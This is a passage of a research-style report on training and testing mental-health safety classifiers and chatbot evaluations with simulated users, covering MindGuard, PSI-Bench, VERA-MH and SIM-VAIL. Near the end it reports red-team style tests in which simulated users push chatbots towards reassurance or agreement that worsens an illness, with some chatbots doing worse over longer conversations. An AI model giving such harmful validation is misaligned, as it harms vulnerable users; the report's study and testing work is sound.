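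The rankings also vary greatly between studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest match to real users on coding, came 27th of 31 on this index with a score of 61.7. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained specifically to simulate users, almost tied with Gemini on coding but came last here with 46.9. Developers therefore can't safely choose a model to simulate users in crisis based on how well it simulates programmers.

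After each conversation, the people filled in a survey about the agent, and the researchers had language models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which they examined most closely, rated the experience much more favourably than people did. Its ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If a developer asked a simulated user whether a chatbot's reply had been comforting, the answer might well also be too favourable.

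The study shows how simulators differ from people playing customers, who had no real flight or refund at stake. Real customers might be curter or angrier. The comparison is useful because the simulators and the people worked from the same instructions.

### Simulated patients with depression

The clinical studies are closer to crisis conversations, but they also compare simulators with stand-ins for real patients. Hoang and colleagues built PSI-Bench around 1,398 English conversations related to depression. In 923 of them, one crowdworker sought help and another offered support. The rest are transcripts of counselling and motivational interviewing. The researchers describe all of them as acted or crowdsourced rather than authentic therapy.

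A simulator received a profile of the patient in each conversation, then talked to an AI counsellor for up to 16 turns. Seven language models each played the patients using two published prompting methods, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, making 14 simulators.

| | Human reference | The 14 simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Average words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
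| Emotionally neutral messages | About 30–50% at any turn | Almost none after the first turn |
| Spread in vocabulary diversity between patients (standard deviation) | 23.8 | 6.9 to 9.8 |

The last row shows that simulated patients differ from each other much less than human patients do in the variety of words they use. Text length could explain part of this gap. Diversity scores are less stable for short texts, so the human patients' shorter texts would produce more varied scores even if their vocabularies were as alike as those of the simulated patients.

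The simulated patients also recovered too fast. A judge model labelled each message according to whether the patient was stuck in a problem, starting to reflect on it, or showing new insight or acceptance. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still stuck. Most simulated patients were no longer stuck by about the third turn, and the share of positive messages was rising by the fourth. Excessive length may contribute to this, because a 150-word message has room for despair, reflection and a plan before the counsellor replies.

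Signs of depression were also spread differently. The researchers counted hesitations, words such as "hopeless", and absolute terms such as "always" and "never". At least one of these appeared in 34% of the human patients' messages and in 92% of the messages from patients played by Llama 3.1 8B under Patient-Ψ, although the signs made up a smaller share of the simulated patients' words.

Hoang and colleagues then asked 20 mental-health professionals, including psychologists, counsellors and social workers, to compare pairs of simulated conversations based on the same profile. The majority choice matched PSI-Bench's ranking in 92% of cases. The professionals criticized the less realistic patients for being too polished and self-aware and for proposing solutions too early. They preferred shorter and more fragmented messages with some hesitation.

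This is good evidence that the benchmark measures something clinicians notice, but the 92% figure probably overstates its precision. The researchers used only pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, and the individual professionals agreed with one another only moderately. Each also read the original human conversation before choosing. PSI-Bench scores similarity to those same conversations, so reading them would have encouraged the professionals to judge by a similar standard. They also saw only the first three patient messages, which is hardly enough to judge the speed of recovery.

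### Virtual patients and actors

In PSI-Bench, the human patients talked to people and the simulated ones to an AI counsellor, so some of the differences could come from the counsellor. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* removes this possibility. It compares language models with the SPs in 21 transcripts of clinicians' interviews about respiratory problems. The researchers wrote up each case as a patient profile and had ten models answer the clinician's original questions one by one, which gave them 1,095 pairs of answers.

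The actors here averaged 12.9 words per turn, close to GPT-4o at 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13.2. Other models wrote much more, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 36.0 words and Mixtral 8x7B 89.7. Some models kept to a human length here while none did in PSI-Bench, possibly because a question about how long a cough has lasted needs only a short answer, unlike a counsellor's question about feelings.

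All ten models stayed closer to the question than the actors did. On one of the researchers' two scales for similarity in meaning between question and answer, the actors scored 0.597 and the models between 0.665 and 0.730. The medical students in Navarra expected real patients to go off on tangents and actors to keep to the script. If they were right, the models would differ even more from real patients than from these actors.

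The models also expressed more emotion than the actors. An automatic classifier rated 69.3% of the actors' answers as neutral, compared with about 51% of the models'. Fear appeared in 2.6% of the actors' answers and about 9.5% of the models'. PSI-Bench also found too few neutral messages from simulated patients, and in both studies the simulated patients seem to have kept returning to how they felt where real people would have just answered the question. Unlike PSI-Bench, the comparison with actors did not check its automatic measures against clinicians' judgments of what sounds realistic.

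All the models used fewer interjections and fillers, such as "um" and "yeah", than the actors, who averaged 1.12 per turn. This difference matters less for simulating chatbot users, because the actors were speaking and chatbot users mostly type. Training a simulator to reproduce spoken fillers could make it less like a real chatbot user.

Using the clinician's original lines allows a clean comparison of single answers, but the clinician can't react to what the model says. The study therefore can't show whether a simulated patient would open up too easily to a kind clinician or forgive a careless one. PSI-Bench lets the conversation develop, but it doesn't test whether patients deny or hide suicidal thoughts. These may be the most important behaviours for a safety classifier, and none of the four studies measured them.

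### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models stay helpful when they play the user. This fits simulated users' thanks, patience with mistakes and early solutions, but the direct evidence is limited. Mehri and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. On writing, its JS divergence from real users was 0.557 before this training and 0.609 after. The increase is consistent with the explanation, but the model was already very far from real users before the training. The researchers tested only one pair of models on one task and call the result preliminary.

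Hoang and colleagues mention the related idea that safety training makes it harder for models to sound depressed, but their experiments don't test it. The virtual patients with respiratory problems expressed more fear and sadness than the actors did, so models can clearly express negative feelings. They may be worse at sustaining a bad mood than at describing one.

Another explanation is that one model usually plays every user, so its habits almost inevitably turn up in all of them. Some of these habits are hard to remove by prompting. Zhou and colleagues found a dash in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages and 1.7% of people's. When they prompted the model to behave more like a human, its figure rose to 73%.

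But switching models may not help much, because many models share the same habits. Mehri and colleagues compared all 24 simulators with one another on both tasks, and 30% of the pairs had a JS divergence below 0.10. No simulator came that close to real users. Models from the same family tended to be the most alike, while a few models, including one trained on real users' messages, differed from the rest. The bad habits therefore seem to come mostly from something many models share, such as their training data or methods, though these comparisons can't show which.

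Personas may also make simulated users less realistic by naming the problem. An example profile in PSI-Bench rates the patient's hopelessness as severe and her resistance to support as "medium", and states that she has a specific plan to end her life. Real people don't come with a summary like this, but a model that has just read one may paraphrase it. A simulated Martin might then open by explaining that losing his job has left him depressed and that he has started to have dark thoughts. The questionnaire studies also found that models tend to report whatever is typical of the condition in the prompt.

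The prompt affects how realistic simulated patients are. With six of the seven models, Patient-Ψ produced clearly more realistic patients than Roleplay-doh, and the choice between them often made more difference than model size. However, the two methods differ in several ways, and none of these studies removed only the diagnosis from the profile.

In the customer study, the people and the simulators read the same task, which spelled out the goal and the details. The people still typed fragments and left things out until the agent asked. This is a reason to doubt that naming the problem is enough to make a simulator tell the whole story at once. Something in the models themselves must also have contributed.

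Prompting models to behave more like real users has had mixed results. Mehri and colleagues had already asked for lazy typing and gradual disclosure in their prompt, but the large gaps still appeared. Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

| Share of messages with | People | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
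|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Politeness moved towards the level seen in real users. Uncertainty had been about as common as in real users but became twice as common, and frustration became rarer even though the model was prompted to express it. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt on one model, and a different prompt might work better. But correcting one behaviour this way may make others less realistic, so developers need to measure those again.

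## Training a safety classifier on simulated users

A safety classifier can learn from imperfect data because it only has to separate risky messages from safe ones. A simulated patient who is too polite and recovers too fast may still describe suicidal thoughts much as a real person would. Knowing how simulated users differ from real ones is therefore not enough to predict how well a classifier trained on simulated users will work, so the classifier has to be tested.

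Farinhas and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, released a pair of classifiers called MindGuard in February 2026. MindGuard is a useful case because they published many of their prompts along with the results.

### MindGuard's training data

The researchers wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts. Each specifies the person the patient model should play, and some also specify what should happen in each turn. In one, a lonely person who works from home makes small talk for five turns, wonders in the next two whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and says at turn 8 that they want to die. The remaining turns add a method and a time. In another, someone is considering a career change, and the prompt requires everything they say to be safe.

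One model, GLM-4.6, played every patient, and two models tuned for mental-health conversations played the therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled each patient message as safe, a self-harm risk or a threat to others. It labelled each conversation five times, and the researchers kept the majority label. Of the 5,812 labelled messages, 62.1% were safe, 21.3% showed a self-harm risk and 16.5% a threat to others. The researchers used these messages to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen, a general-purpose safety classifier.

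The scenarios include some of the behaviour that simulated patients often lack. Some stay ambiguous to the end, and some de-escalate. The safe messages include histories of trauma, metaphors about death, and passive suicidal thoughts (such as wishing to be dead without intending to act on it) from people with strong reasons to live. A classifier that only looked for sad or violent words would do badly on these messages.

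The judge read the whole conversation before labelling any of it, while a classifier in use has only the messages so far. Suppose the simulated Martin says that he gave his brother his records, and three messages later reveals a plan to kill himself. The judge may label the remark about the records as risky because it has read the plan. The researchers chose this method to get better labels, and they prompted the judge to classify each message on its own content. Still, labels made with hindsight could train the classifier to catch early hints, or to flag people who are giving things away only because they are clearing out a flat.

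### Ten psychologists playing patients

For the test, ten licensed clinical psychologists played patients in chats with a therapist model. They worked from seven patient types, such as a young professional and an electrician with a family, and played each at low and high risk. Three other psychologists labelled every message without seeing the messages that followed it, and each message received the label most of them chose. The test contained 67 conversations with 1,134 patient messages.

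| Classifier | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 0.953 | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 0.795 | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 0.740 | 71.3% |

The Qwen3Guard-Gen row is the most useful for judging the simulated patients, because MindGuard 8B is the same model with extra training. That training cut the false positive rate by about four fifths, but some of the gain may have come from learning what Sword Health counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Gen had to use its own categories, while the researchers gave the Llama Guard and gpt-oss models their definitions of unsafe content in the prompt. Given those definitions, Llama Guard 3 8B came fairly close to MindGuard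 without any training on the simulated patients.

The test set also has only 42 unsafe messages, about 3.7% of the total, and they came from about 17 conversations. A sensitivity of 90% means catching 38 of the 42. If the messages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 96%, but it should be wider because several came from the same conversation. The researchers also used the test data to find the threshold for 90% sensitivity. A developer has to set the threshold before the real messages arrive, and may get a different sensitivity.

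The result shows that a classifier can learn from patients played by a language model and then work on patients played by psychologists. This is evidence of transfer, since people rather than GLM-4.6 wrote the test messages. But the psychologists resemble standardized patients. They portrayed risk on purpose, knew the recognized signs, and were told to chat for 25 minutes and write at least ten messages. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the classifier would perform on a user who denies everything or leaves after two lines.

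*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (October 2026) describes an agent that learned to interview patients by practising on simulated ones. The agent scored nearly twice as high as its base model on a clinical rubric, as graded by another language model. The researchers evaluated it with standardized or simulated patients, and they say the results demonstrate interviewing skill in controlled settings, not safety in real care.

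Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether MindGuard makes a whole chatbot safer. A patient model started with something harmless, such as stress at work, and brought up a crisis at a set turn. Whenever the classifier flagged a message, the therapist model received an instruction to respond to the danger. Across 725 conversations with GLM-4.6 as the therapist, the share of crises that got no immediate safety response fell from 25.1% to 7.6% when the researchers added MindGuard 4B.

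GLM-4.6 played the patients and wrote the labels for the training data, and it also judged this test. If it tends to miss some way of hinting at suicide, it may rarely use that hint when playing patients, may label it as safe, and may fail to detect when the chatbot ignores it. The researchers describe this test as an illustrative demonstration.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

The ways in which training data can differ from real use have different remedies, so it helps to define them exactly. Let *x* be a message together with the conversation before it, and *y* its correct label, safe or unsafe. The data then have a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which we can split in two ways:

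*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*).

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y* given *x*) stays the same | Real users write more three-word messages |
| Changed prevalence | *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* given *y*) stays the same | Far fewer real messages are unsafe |
| Changed labels | *P*(*y* given *x*) changes | The same message counts as safe in training and unsafe in use |
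| Missing behaviour | Some *x* occurs in use but has probability zero in training | No simulated user writes in a private code |

Several of these usually happen at once. A simulator that makes every suicidal patient articulate changes the inputs and leaves out inarticulate patients altogether.

Labels can change because someone redefines the risk. MindGuard's labelling prompt limited the judge to what users say or plan themselves, excluding what other people do to them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, a later study also from Sword Health, counted any sign that a child or dependent adult might be suffering abuse. The message "my sister's boyfriend hits her little boy" would be safe under the labelling prompt but a risk under the later definition. The threshold for an unsafe label also changed, from a majority of the psychologists in MindGuard's test set to a single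 annotator in the later study.

### What reweighting can repair

If the developer knows how the training data differ from use, the standard repair is to make some training examples count for more than others. The classifier should have a low average loss, meaning few and small errors, on the messages it will meet in use. We can write that average in terms of the training data:

average loss in use = Σ *P*_train(*x*, *y*) × *w*(*x*, *y*) × loss(*x*, *y*), where *w* = *P*_use / *P*_train.

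For a pure prevalence shift, *w* depends only on the label. MindGuard's training data were 37.8% unsafe. If 0.05% of messages in use are unsafe, each unsafe training message gets a weight of 0.0005/0.378, or about 0.0013, and each safe one gets 0.9995/0.622, or about 1.6. A developer can also leave the training alone and correct the scores afterwards, by multiplying the odds:

odds in use = odds in training × (odds of an unsafe message in use / odds of an unsafe message in training).

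A message that the classifier scores at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being unsafe before the correction, and a probability of about 0.7% after it. The correction makes the probabilities accurate but keeps the messages in the same order, so AUROC and the tradeoff between catching more unsafe messages and raising fewer false alarms don't change.

Changed inputs cost more to repair. Take an invented set of 1,000 simulated messages of which 5% are terse, when 60% of real messages are. Each of the 50 terse messages gets a weight of 12, and each of the others about 0.42. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

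effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*² = 1,000² / 7,368 ≈ 136.

The classifier now learns mostly from 50 messages, and any oddity in them counts twelve times. If the simulator happened to make all its terse users angry, the classifier would learn to associate terseness with anger.

If none of the 1,000 messages is terse, the weight is 60% divided by zero, and there are no terse messages to apply it to. Running the same simulator for longer won't help if it never writes tersely. Similarly, reweighting can correct for too many suicidal users, but it can't add suicidal users who deny being suicidal if the data has none.

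The effect on sensitivity is easy to work out. If a share *m* of risky messages in use shows behaviour that is missing from the training data,

sensitivity in use = (1 − *m*) × sensitivity on familiar behaviour + *m* × sensitivity on missing behaviour.

Suppose 20% of real users' risky messages are of kinds the simulator doesn't produce (*m* = 20%), and the classifier catches 30% of those and 90% of the rest. It then catches 78% of risky messages overall, but its sensitivity on a test set from the same simulator would still be 90%.

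The 30% figure is hypothetical, and the real one could be much higher. MindGuard started from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it may well recognize a cry for help that no simulated patient wrote. Training on real users doesn't guarantee complete coverage either, as the Ash classifier that Stamatis and colleagues audited learned from real usage and still missed a user's private code. But nobody can estimate a classifier's sensitivity to a behaviour from simulated conversations that lack it.

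### How many flags would be right

The table shows the positive predictive value (PPV) from the earlier formula for different shares of unsafe messages, holding MindGuard 8B's sensitivity at 90% and its false positive rate at 3.1%.

| Share of messages that are unsafe | Positive predictive value | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 37.8% (MindGuard's training data) | 95% | 0.06 |
| 3.7% (the psychologists' test) | 53% | 0.9 |
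| 0.05% (OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT) | 1.4% | 69 |

In a million messages at the lowest prevalence, 500 would be unsafe. The classifier would catch 450 of them and also flag about 31,000 safe messages. That might be acceptable if a flag only shows a helpline banner. But if every flag goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer will spend nearly all their time reading safe messages.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045% for half the flags to be correct at that prevalence. The psychologists' test is far too small to measure such a rate, because a classifier that good would average about half a false positive on its 1,092 safe messages. Even a result with no false positives would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 0.27%.

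These figures assume that the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in real use as in the test, which they probably aren't. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with their mental health. A classifier should be less likely to flag a request for a soup recipe than a conversation about grief, so its false positive rate could be much lower than 3.1%. But its sensitivity could fall if real people in danger express themselves less clearly than psychologists do. OpenAI's estimate also covers only suicidal messages, whereas MindGuard's unsafe messages include threats to others.

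Unsafe messages would be more common on a mental-health app than on ChatGPT. If they made up 1% of the app's messages, the same two rates would give a PPV of about 23%.

### A model trained on simulated questionnaires

No version of MindGuard was trained on real patients, so we can't tell how much training on simulated ones hurt its performance. *The Average Patient* compares training on simulated and real people, using questionnaire answers instead of conversations. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from the first eight answers on the PHQ-9 whether someone reports any thoughts of death or self-harm on the ninth. They trained one version on each of the 17 language models' simulated patients and others on real survey respondents, then tested them all on 5,747 real people who had at least mild symptoms. The researchers stress that predicting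 the ninth answer is not the same as predicting suicide risk.

The versions trained on simulated patients were far too confident. When the first eight answers totalled less than 10, they predicted a near-zero chance of such thoughts. For totals of 15 or more, they predicted a 73–99% chance, but the true figure was 38.5–57.5%.

The researchers summarized this overconfidence with a calibration slope, which comes from fitting

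log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the prediction.

A slope *b* of 1 means the predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The slope was 0.17 to 0.27 for the versions trained on simulated patients and 0.83 for the version trained on real people. With a slope of 0.2 and *a* at zero, a predicted probability of 95% corresponds to an actual probability of about 64%, and 5% corresponds to about 36%.

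The models trained on simulated patients were better at ranking people. Their AUROC was 0.72 to 0.81, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for versions trained on the same number of randomly chosen real people. This comparison slightly favors the simulated patients, because more of them had severe symptoms, and such cases are useful for learning this task. When the researchers chose real people with the same symptom totals, training on simulated patients gave a lower AUROC for 16 of the 17 models, though only by 0.027 on average.

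To find the source of this loss, the researchers chose the real people again, this time matching them to the simulated patients on the ninth answer as well. The difference disappeared, so the main fault was that the simulated patients reported suicidal thoughts at the wrong rate for their severity. In the terms used above, this is a changed label, because the question meant the same thing in both groups but the same eight answers came with a different chance of a yes on the ninth.

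The researchers used 1,000 real respondents to estimate *a* and *b* and correct the predictions, which brought the size of the errors close to that of the versions trained on real people. A developer of a text classifier could try the same correction but would need more than 1,000 messages. Many people with depressive symptoms report thoughts of death, whereas 1,000 random messages at a prevalence of 0.05% would contain, on average, only 0.5 risky messages.

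The experiment also tested adding simulated patients to real training data. This raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 when the real training set was small, but it made the predicted probabilities less accurate once the set included 100 or more real people. Simulated patients may therefore be worth including if a developer only wants to rank messages for review, but a developer who needs accurate probabilities should recalibrate the scores on real people afterwards.

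### Classifiers on text from elsewhere

Sword Health later tested a classifier on text from other sources. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* used a 4-billion-parameter model that the company trained in the same way as MindGuard, but on revised and extended data. The researchers ran it on parts of two public datasets. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 contains single prompts written by people, and CRADLE Bench contains single Reddit posts about mental health. They also tried a "pass-gate", in which GPT-5-chat checks every flag and discards those it classifies as mistaken.

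| Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 4B, psychologists playing patients | 90% | 4.1% |
| Later classifier, Aegis 2.0 | 88.8% | 10.0% |
| Later classifier, CRADLE Bench | 89.0% | 7.5% |
| Later classifier with pass-gate, Aegis 2.0 | 87.7% | 1.6% |
| Later classifier with pass-gate, CRADLE Bench | 88.1% | 5.9% |

The Reddit result is probably the best evidence for training on simulated patients, because the classifier caught nearly nine in ten of the risky posts that people wrote about their own lives. The false positive rate on outside text was about twice what MindGuard 4B had with the psychologists, but the pass-gate removed many of the false positives with almost no loss of sensitivity. The rows are only loosely comparable, since the classifier, the threshold and the labels all differ. Reddit users also usually explain their situation to strangers from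 the start, while chatbot users may reveal theirs in pieces or never.

The same study also tested the whole system, including the pass-gate, on 662 simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. It flagged 92% of the conversations that contained a risk, but only 57% of the individual risky messages. The first figure can be higher because one flag is enough to catch a conversation, even one with six risky messages. The second figure is also lower because a message counted as risky if any one psychologist considered it risky.

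On average, the system first flagged a conversation 1.9 turns later than the psychologists did, although in the typical conversation there was no delay. Which figure matters depends on how long the user stays, and a real user, unlike a simulated patient, may close the app before a late flag appears.

False alarms also rose in a test by the health technology company Verily. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter developed with 1,800 messages written by language models. The filter is a GPT model with a detailed prompt, and the paper doesn't describe any training on those messages, so its evidence is more about developing a filter with simulated text than about training one.

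On the simulated messages, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 0.8%. On 794 messages from Aegis 2.0, sensitivity was almost unchanged at 98.2%, but the false positive rate was 14.1%. At a prevalence of 2%, which Nelson and colleagues use as an example, the PPV would be 72% with the rates from the simulated messages and about 12% with the rates from Aegis 2.0.

The simulated safe messages were probably too easy to classify. They were about appointments, insurance bills, lab results and diets, and none of them sounded dangerous. Most of the crisis messages were obvious too, with 91% expressing the danger directly. The messages did have typos, abbreviations and emojis, so each would have looked realistic on its own.

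Even the outside messages may not have come from people in trouble. Nelson and colleagues call the Aegis messages "human data" in one place and say in another that all the messages in the study were simulated. Both statements would be true if people had made up the messages.

Verily's comparison with OpenAI's moderation model also shows how much detection rates depend on the definition of a crisis. The moderation model caught 41.9% of the simulated crises and 88.2% of those from Aegis. The simulated crises included neglect, psychosis and substance misuse, some of which the model has no category for, while the Aegis messages were about suicide and self-harm. When a specialized classifier beats a general one by a wide margin, much of its lead may come from using the same definition of a crisis as the test.

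### Simulated text alone or with real text

Studies of other harmful text have had mixed results on whether synthetic data can replace real data, according to *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), which compares generated and authentic cyberbullying conversations. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025), Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences. Models trained on these did consistently worse than models trained on human examples, by up to 30% on combined measures of quality. However, the task was to rewrite toxic text politely, which is harder to get right than a yes-or-no flag.

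More positive results often come from work that kept some real data. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a study of Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts in which a mixture of synthetic and real posts worked best. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found that adding synthetic posts on selected topics helped a model detect suicidal thoughts, but left open how well this works for other platforms and groups of people.

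*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews a project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on these labels matched ones trained on human labels, which is encouraging for the judge in a system like MindGuard's. But this result is about synthetic labels rather than synthetic text, so it doesn't show whether simulated patients can write what real patients write. The review also warns that generated abusive text can carry over the biases of the models that wrote it.

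*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to detect risks in young people's chats with AI, including grooming, manipulation and self-harm. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 shared 344 real conversations, which the researchers cut into 3,999 short exchanges. Language models wrote another 8,450 exchanges to cover risks that the real chats rarely contained. To test what each kind of data adds, the researchers trained the classifier on both kinds, and again with one kind removed.

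| Training data | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 89% | 88% |
| Synthetic only | 88% | 80% |
| Real only | 67% | 88% |

When trained without the synthetic exchanges, the classifier missed a third of the risky test exchanges. But 73% of the test exchanges were also synthetic and came from the same process as the training data, so some of the gain in sensitivity must come from training on the same kind of text. Removing the synthetic exchanges also cut the training set by about two thirds, which could lower sensitivity by itself. That fraction is based on the paper's totals, which don't match its stated breakdown.

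The real chats helped even though most of the test favoured the synthetic data, which makes their benefit harder to dismiss. The figures imply about 410 false alarms among the 1,069 safe exchanges without the real chats, and about 225 with them. Real teenagers presumably supplied safe but odd conversations that the generator did not. Even the full classifier misjudged some of these, such as by flagging role-play with film characters like the killer Michael Myers as violence.

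The generator also left gaps that Yu and colleagues could identify in advance. They had chosen DeepSeek R1 to write the dialogues because it refused less often than other models, but for six of their 91 types of risk the models still refused every time. These included an AI initiating abusive sexual interactions and helping to simulate child abuse. They decided on ethical grounds not to write such examples by hand, so their synthetic data contains no examples of some of the most serious risks a young user could face.

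## Testing safety with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to check how a chatbot treats people at risk before releasing it. Most published tests of this kind score the chatbot's replies, not the classifier that runs alongside it. But as with classifier tests, a system can pass simply because the simulated users were easy to recognize as being in danger.

### How a VERA-MH test runs

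VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, built mainly by staff at the mental-health company Spring Health. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has three steps.

First, a language model plays the user, following one of 100 personas. Each persona sets details such as the user's age, money worries, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts, current suicide risk and openness about it. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and ten controls are at no risk. The model then talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns.

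Second, a judge model reads the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions fall under five headings: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the proper limits of an AI. Each question describes a fault, and the worst faults come first. The first "yes" under a heading sets the rating to "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", and the judge moves on to the next heading. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if every answer is "no".

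Third, the program adds up the ratings. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona and two judgements of each conversation, which gives 100 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 ratings. This cost about $220 per chatbot in May 2026, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new version.

Suppose the simulated Martin, who is at high risk but reluctant to say so, mentions giving away his records, and the chatbot replies with more advice about bedtimes. The judge would probably rate this "high potential for harm" on detecting risk, because the chatbot didn't respond to the hint. If the chatbot had said it was worried about him but never asked about suicide, it would pass on detecting risk but fail on asking about it.

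The team has corrected some unrealistic behaviour. Early simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Current ones can leave the conversation when they no longer expect anything useful, and many do, apparently in frustration.

Other choices make the simulated users less like a real population. Within each risk level, the team assigned the other characteristics randomly and independently. This guarantees variety, but in real life such characteristics are correlated. For example, isolated people may also have poor access to care. The personas are also public, so a developer could tune a chatbot to do well on them.

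VERA-MH evaluates only the text that the chatbot's model returns to a program. It doesn't cover pop-ups, helpline banners or human reviewers, so it can't show whether a safety classifier would have caught a risk the chatbot missed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, points out that tests almost never use the apps and websites where people talk to chatbots.

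### Agreement about scores and realism of users

The 90 conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* came from an earlier version of VERA-MH. Three language models each played all ten personas with each of three chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| What the study checked | Result |
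|---|---|
| Clinicians' agreement with one another on the chatbot's safety | alpha 0.77 |
| Judge model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus | alpha 0.81 |
| Clinicians' rating of the user's suicide risk matched the persona | 71.6% of ratings |
| Clinicians' rating of the user's openness matched the persona | 36.5% of ratings |
| Average realism of the user's way of communicating, from 1 to 5 | 2.9 |

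The first two rows are good evidence that a model can score these conversations much as clinicians do, though not perfectly. The four judge models the study tried matched 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm". All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide, which may have raised their agreement with each other.

The clinicians and the judge could agree often even if the simulated users were unrealistic. They might have agreed even more often if every simulated user had announced a suicide plan in the first message, since their agreement tended to be higher in conversations where the user was at imminent risk or very open about it.

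The result on openness is the most worrying for testing hidden risk. The personas set openness at low, moderate or high, and clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level 36.5% of the time. Given how often the clinicians chose each level, random matching would have produced a figure between about 27% and 45%, so the result is no better than we'd expect if the instruction had no effect. Some of the mismatch may come from clinicians judging openness inconsistently. But a developer who reported results for "low-disclosure users" from these conversations would be relying on a label that most of the conversations didn't support.

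This makes one of the chatbots' best results hard to interpret. They failed to notice risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, which may mean that they are very good at noticing risk or that the simulated users made it easy to notice. They did worse at asking whether the user was suicidal or currently safe, which they failed to do in 144 of 270 ratings.

Models can follow some instructions about how to play a user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) had a model play distressed users in 16-turn conversations, once with a delusional belief and once without. Human annotators' labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (weighted kappa 0.81) and moderately with the intended delusion (kappa 0.57). How openly a simulated user discloses may be harder to control, because it depends partly on what the chatbot asks.

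The clinicians' realism scores are also hard to interpret. Belli and colleagues warn that clinicians may compare a simulated user with a therapy client, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Clinicians could therefore rate a blunt message as unrealistic even when a real user would write it.

### Looking for failures with SIM-VAIL

VERA-MH covers only suicide. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots for replies that seem kind but worsen an illness. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask whether a door handle has contaminated them. If the chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a while and then ask again, and each reassurance strengthens the habit of seeking it.

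The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things the user might want, such as permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored every turn.

The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their behaviour also tended to get worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest.

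These simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail. The depressed user who wants agreement, for example, has instructions to push the chatbot towards confirming that nothing will improve. SIM-VAIL runs on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that lets the simulating model rewind a conversation and end it once the model has achieved its aim. This finds failures efficiently, but their frequency depends on how hard the model pushes. Simulated users pressing harder could also partly explain the worsening over time, although some real users would do the same.

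### A person playing "Lee"

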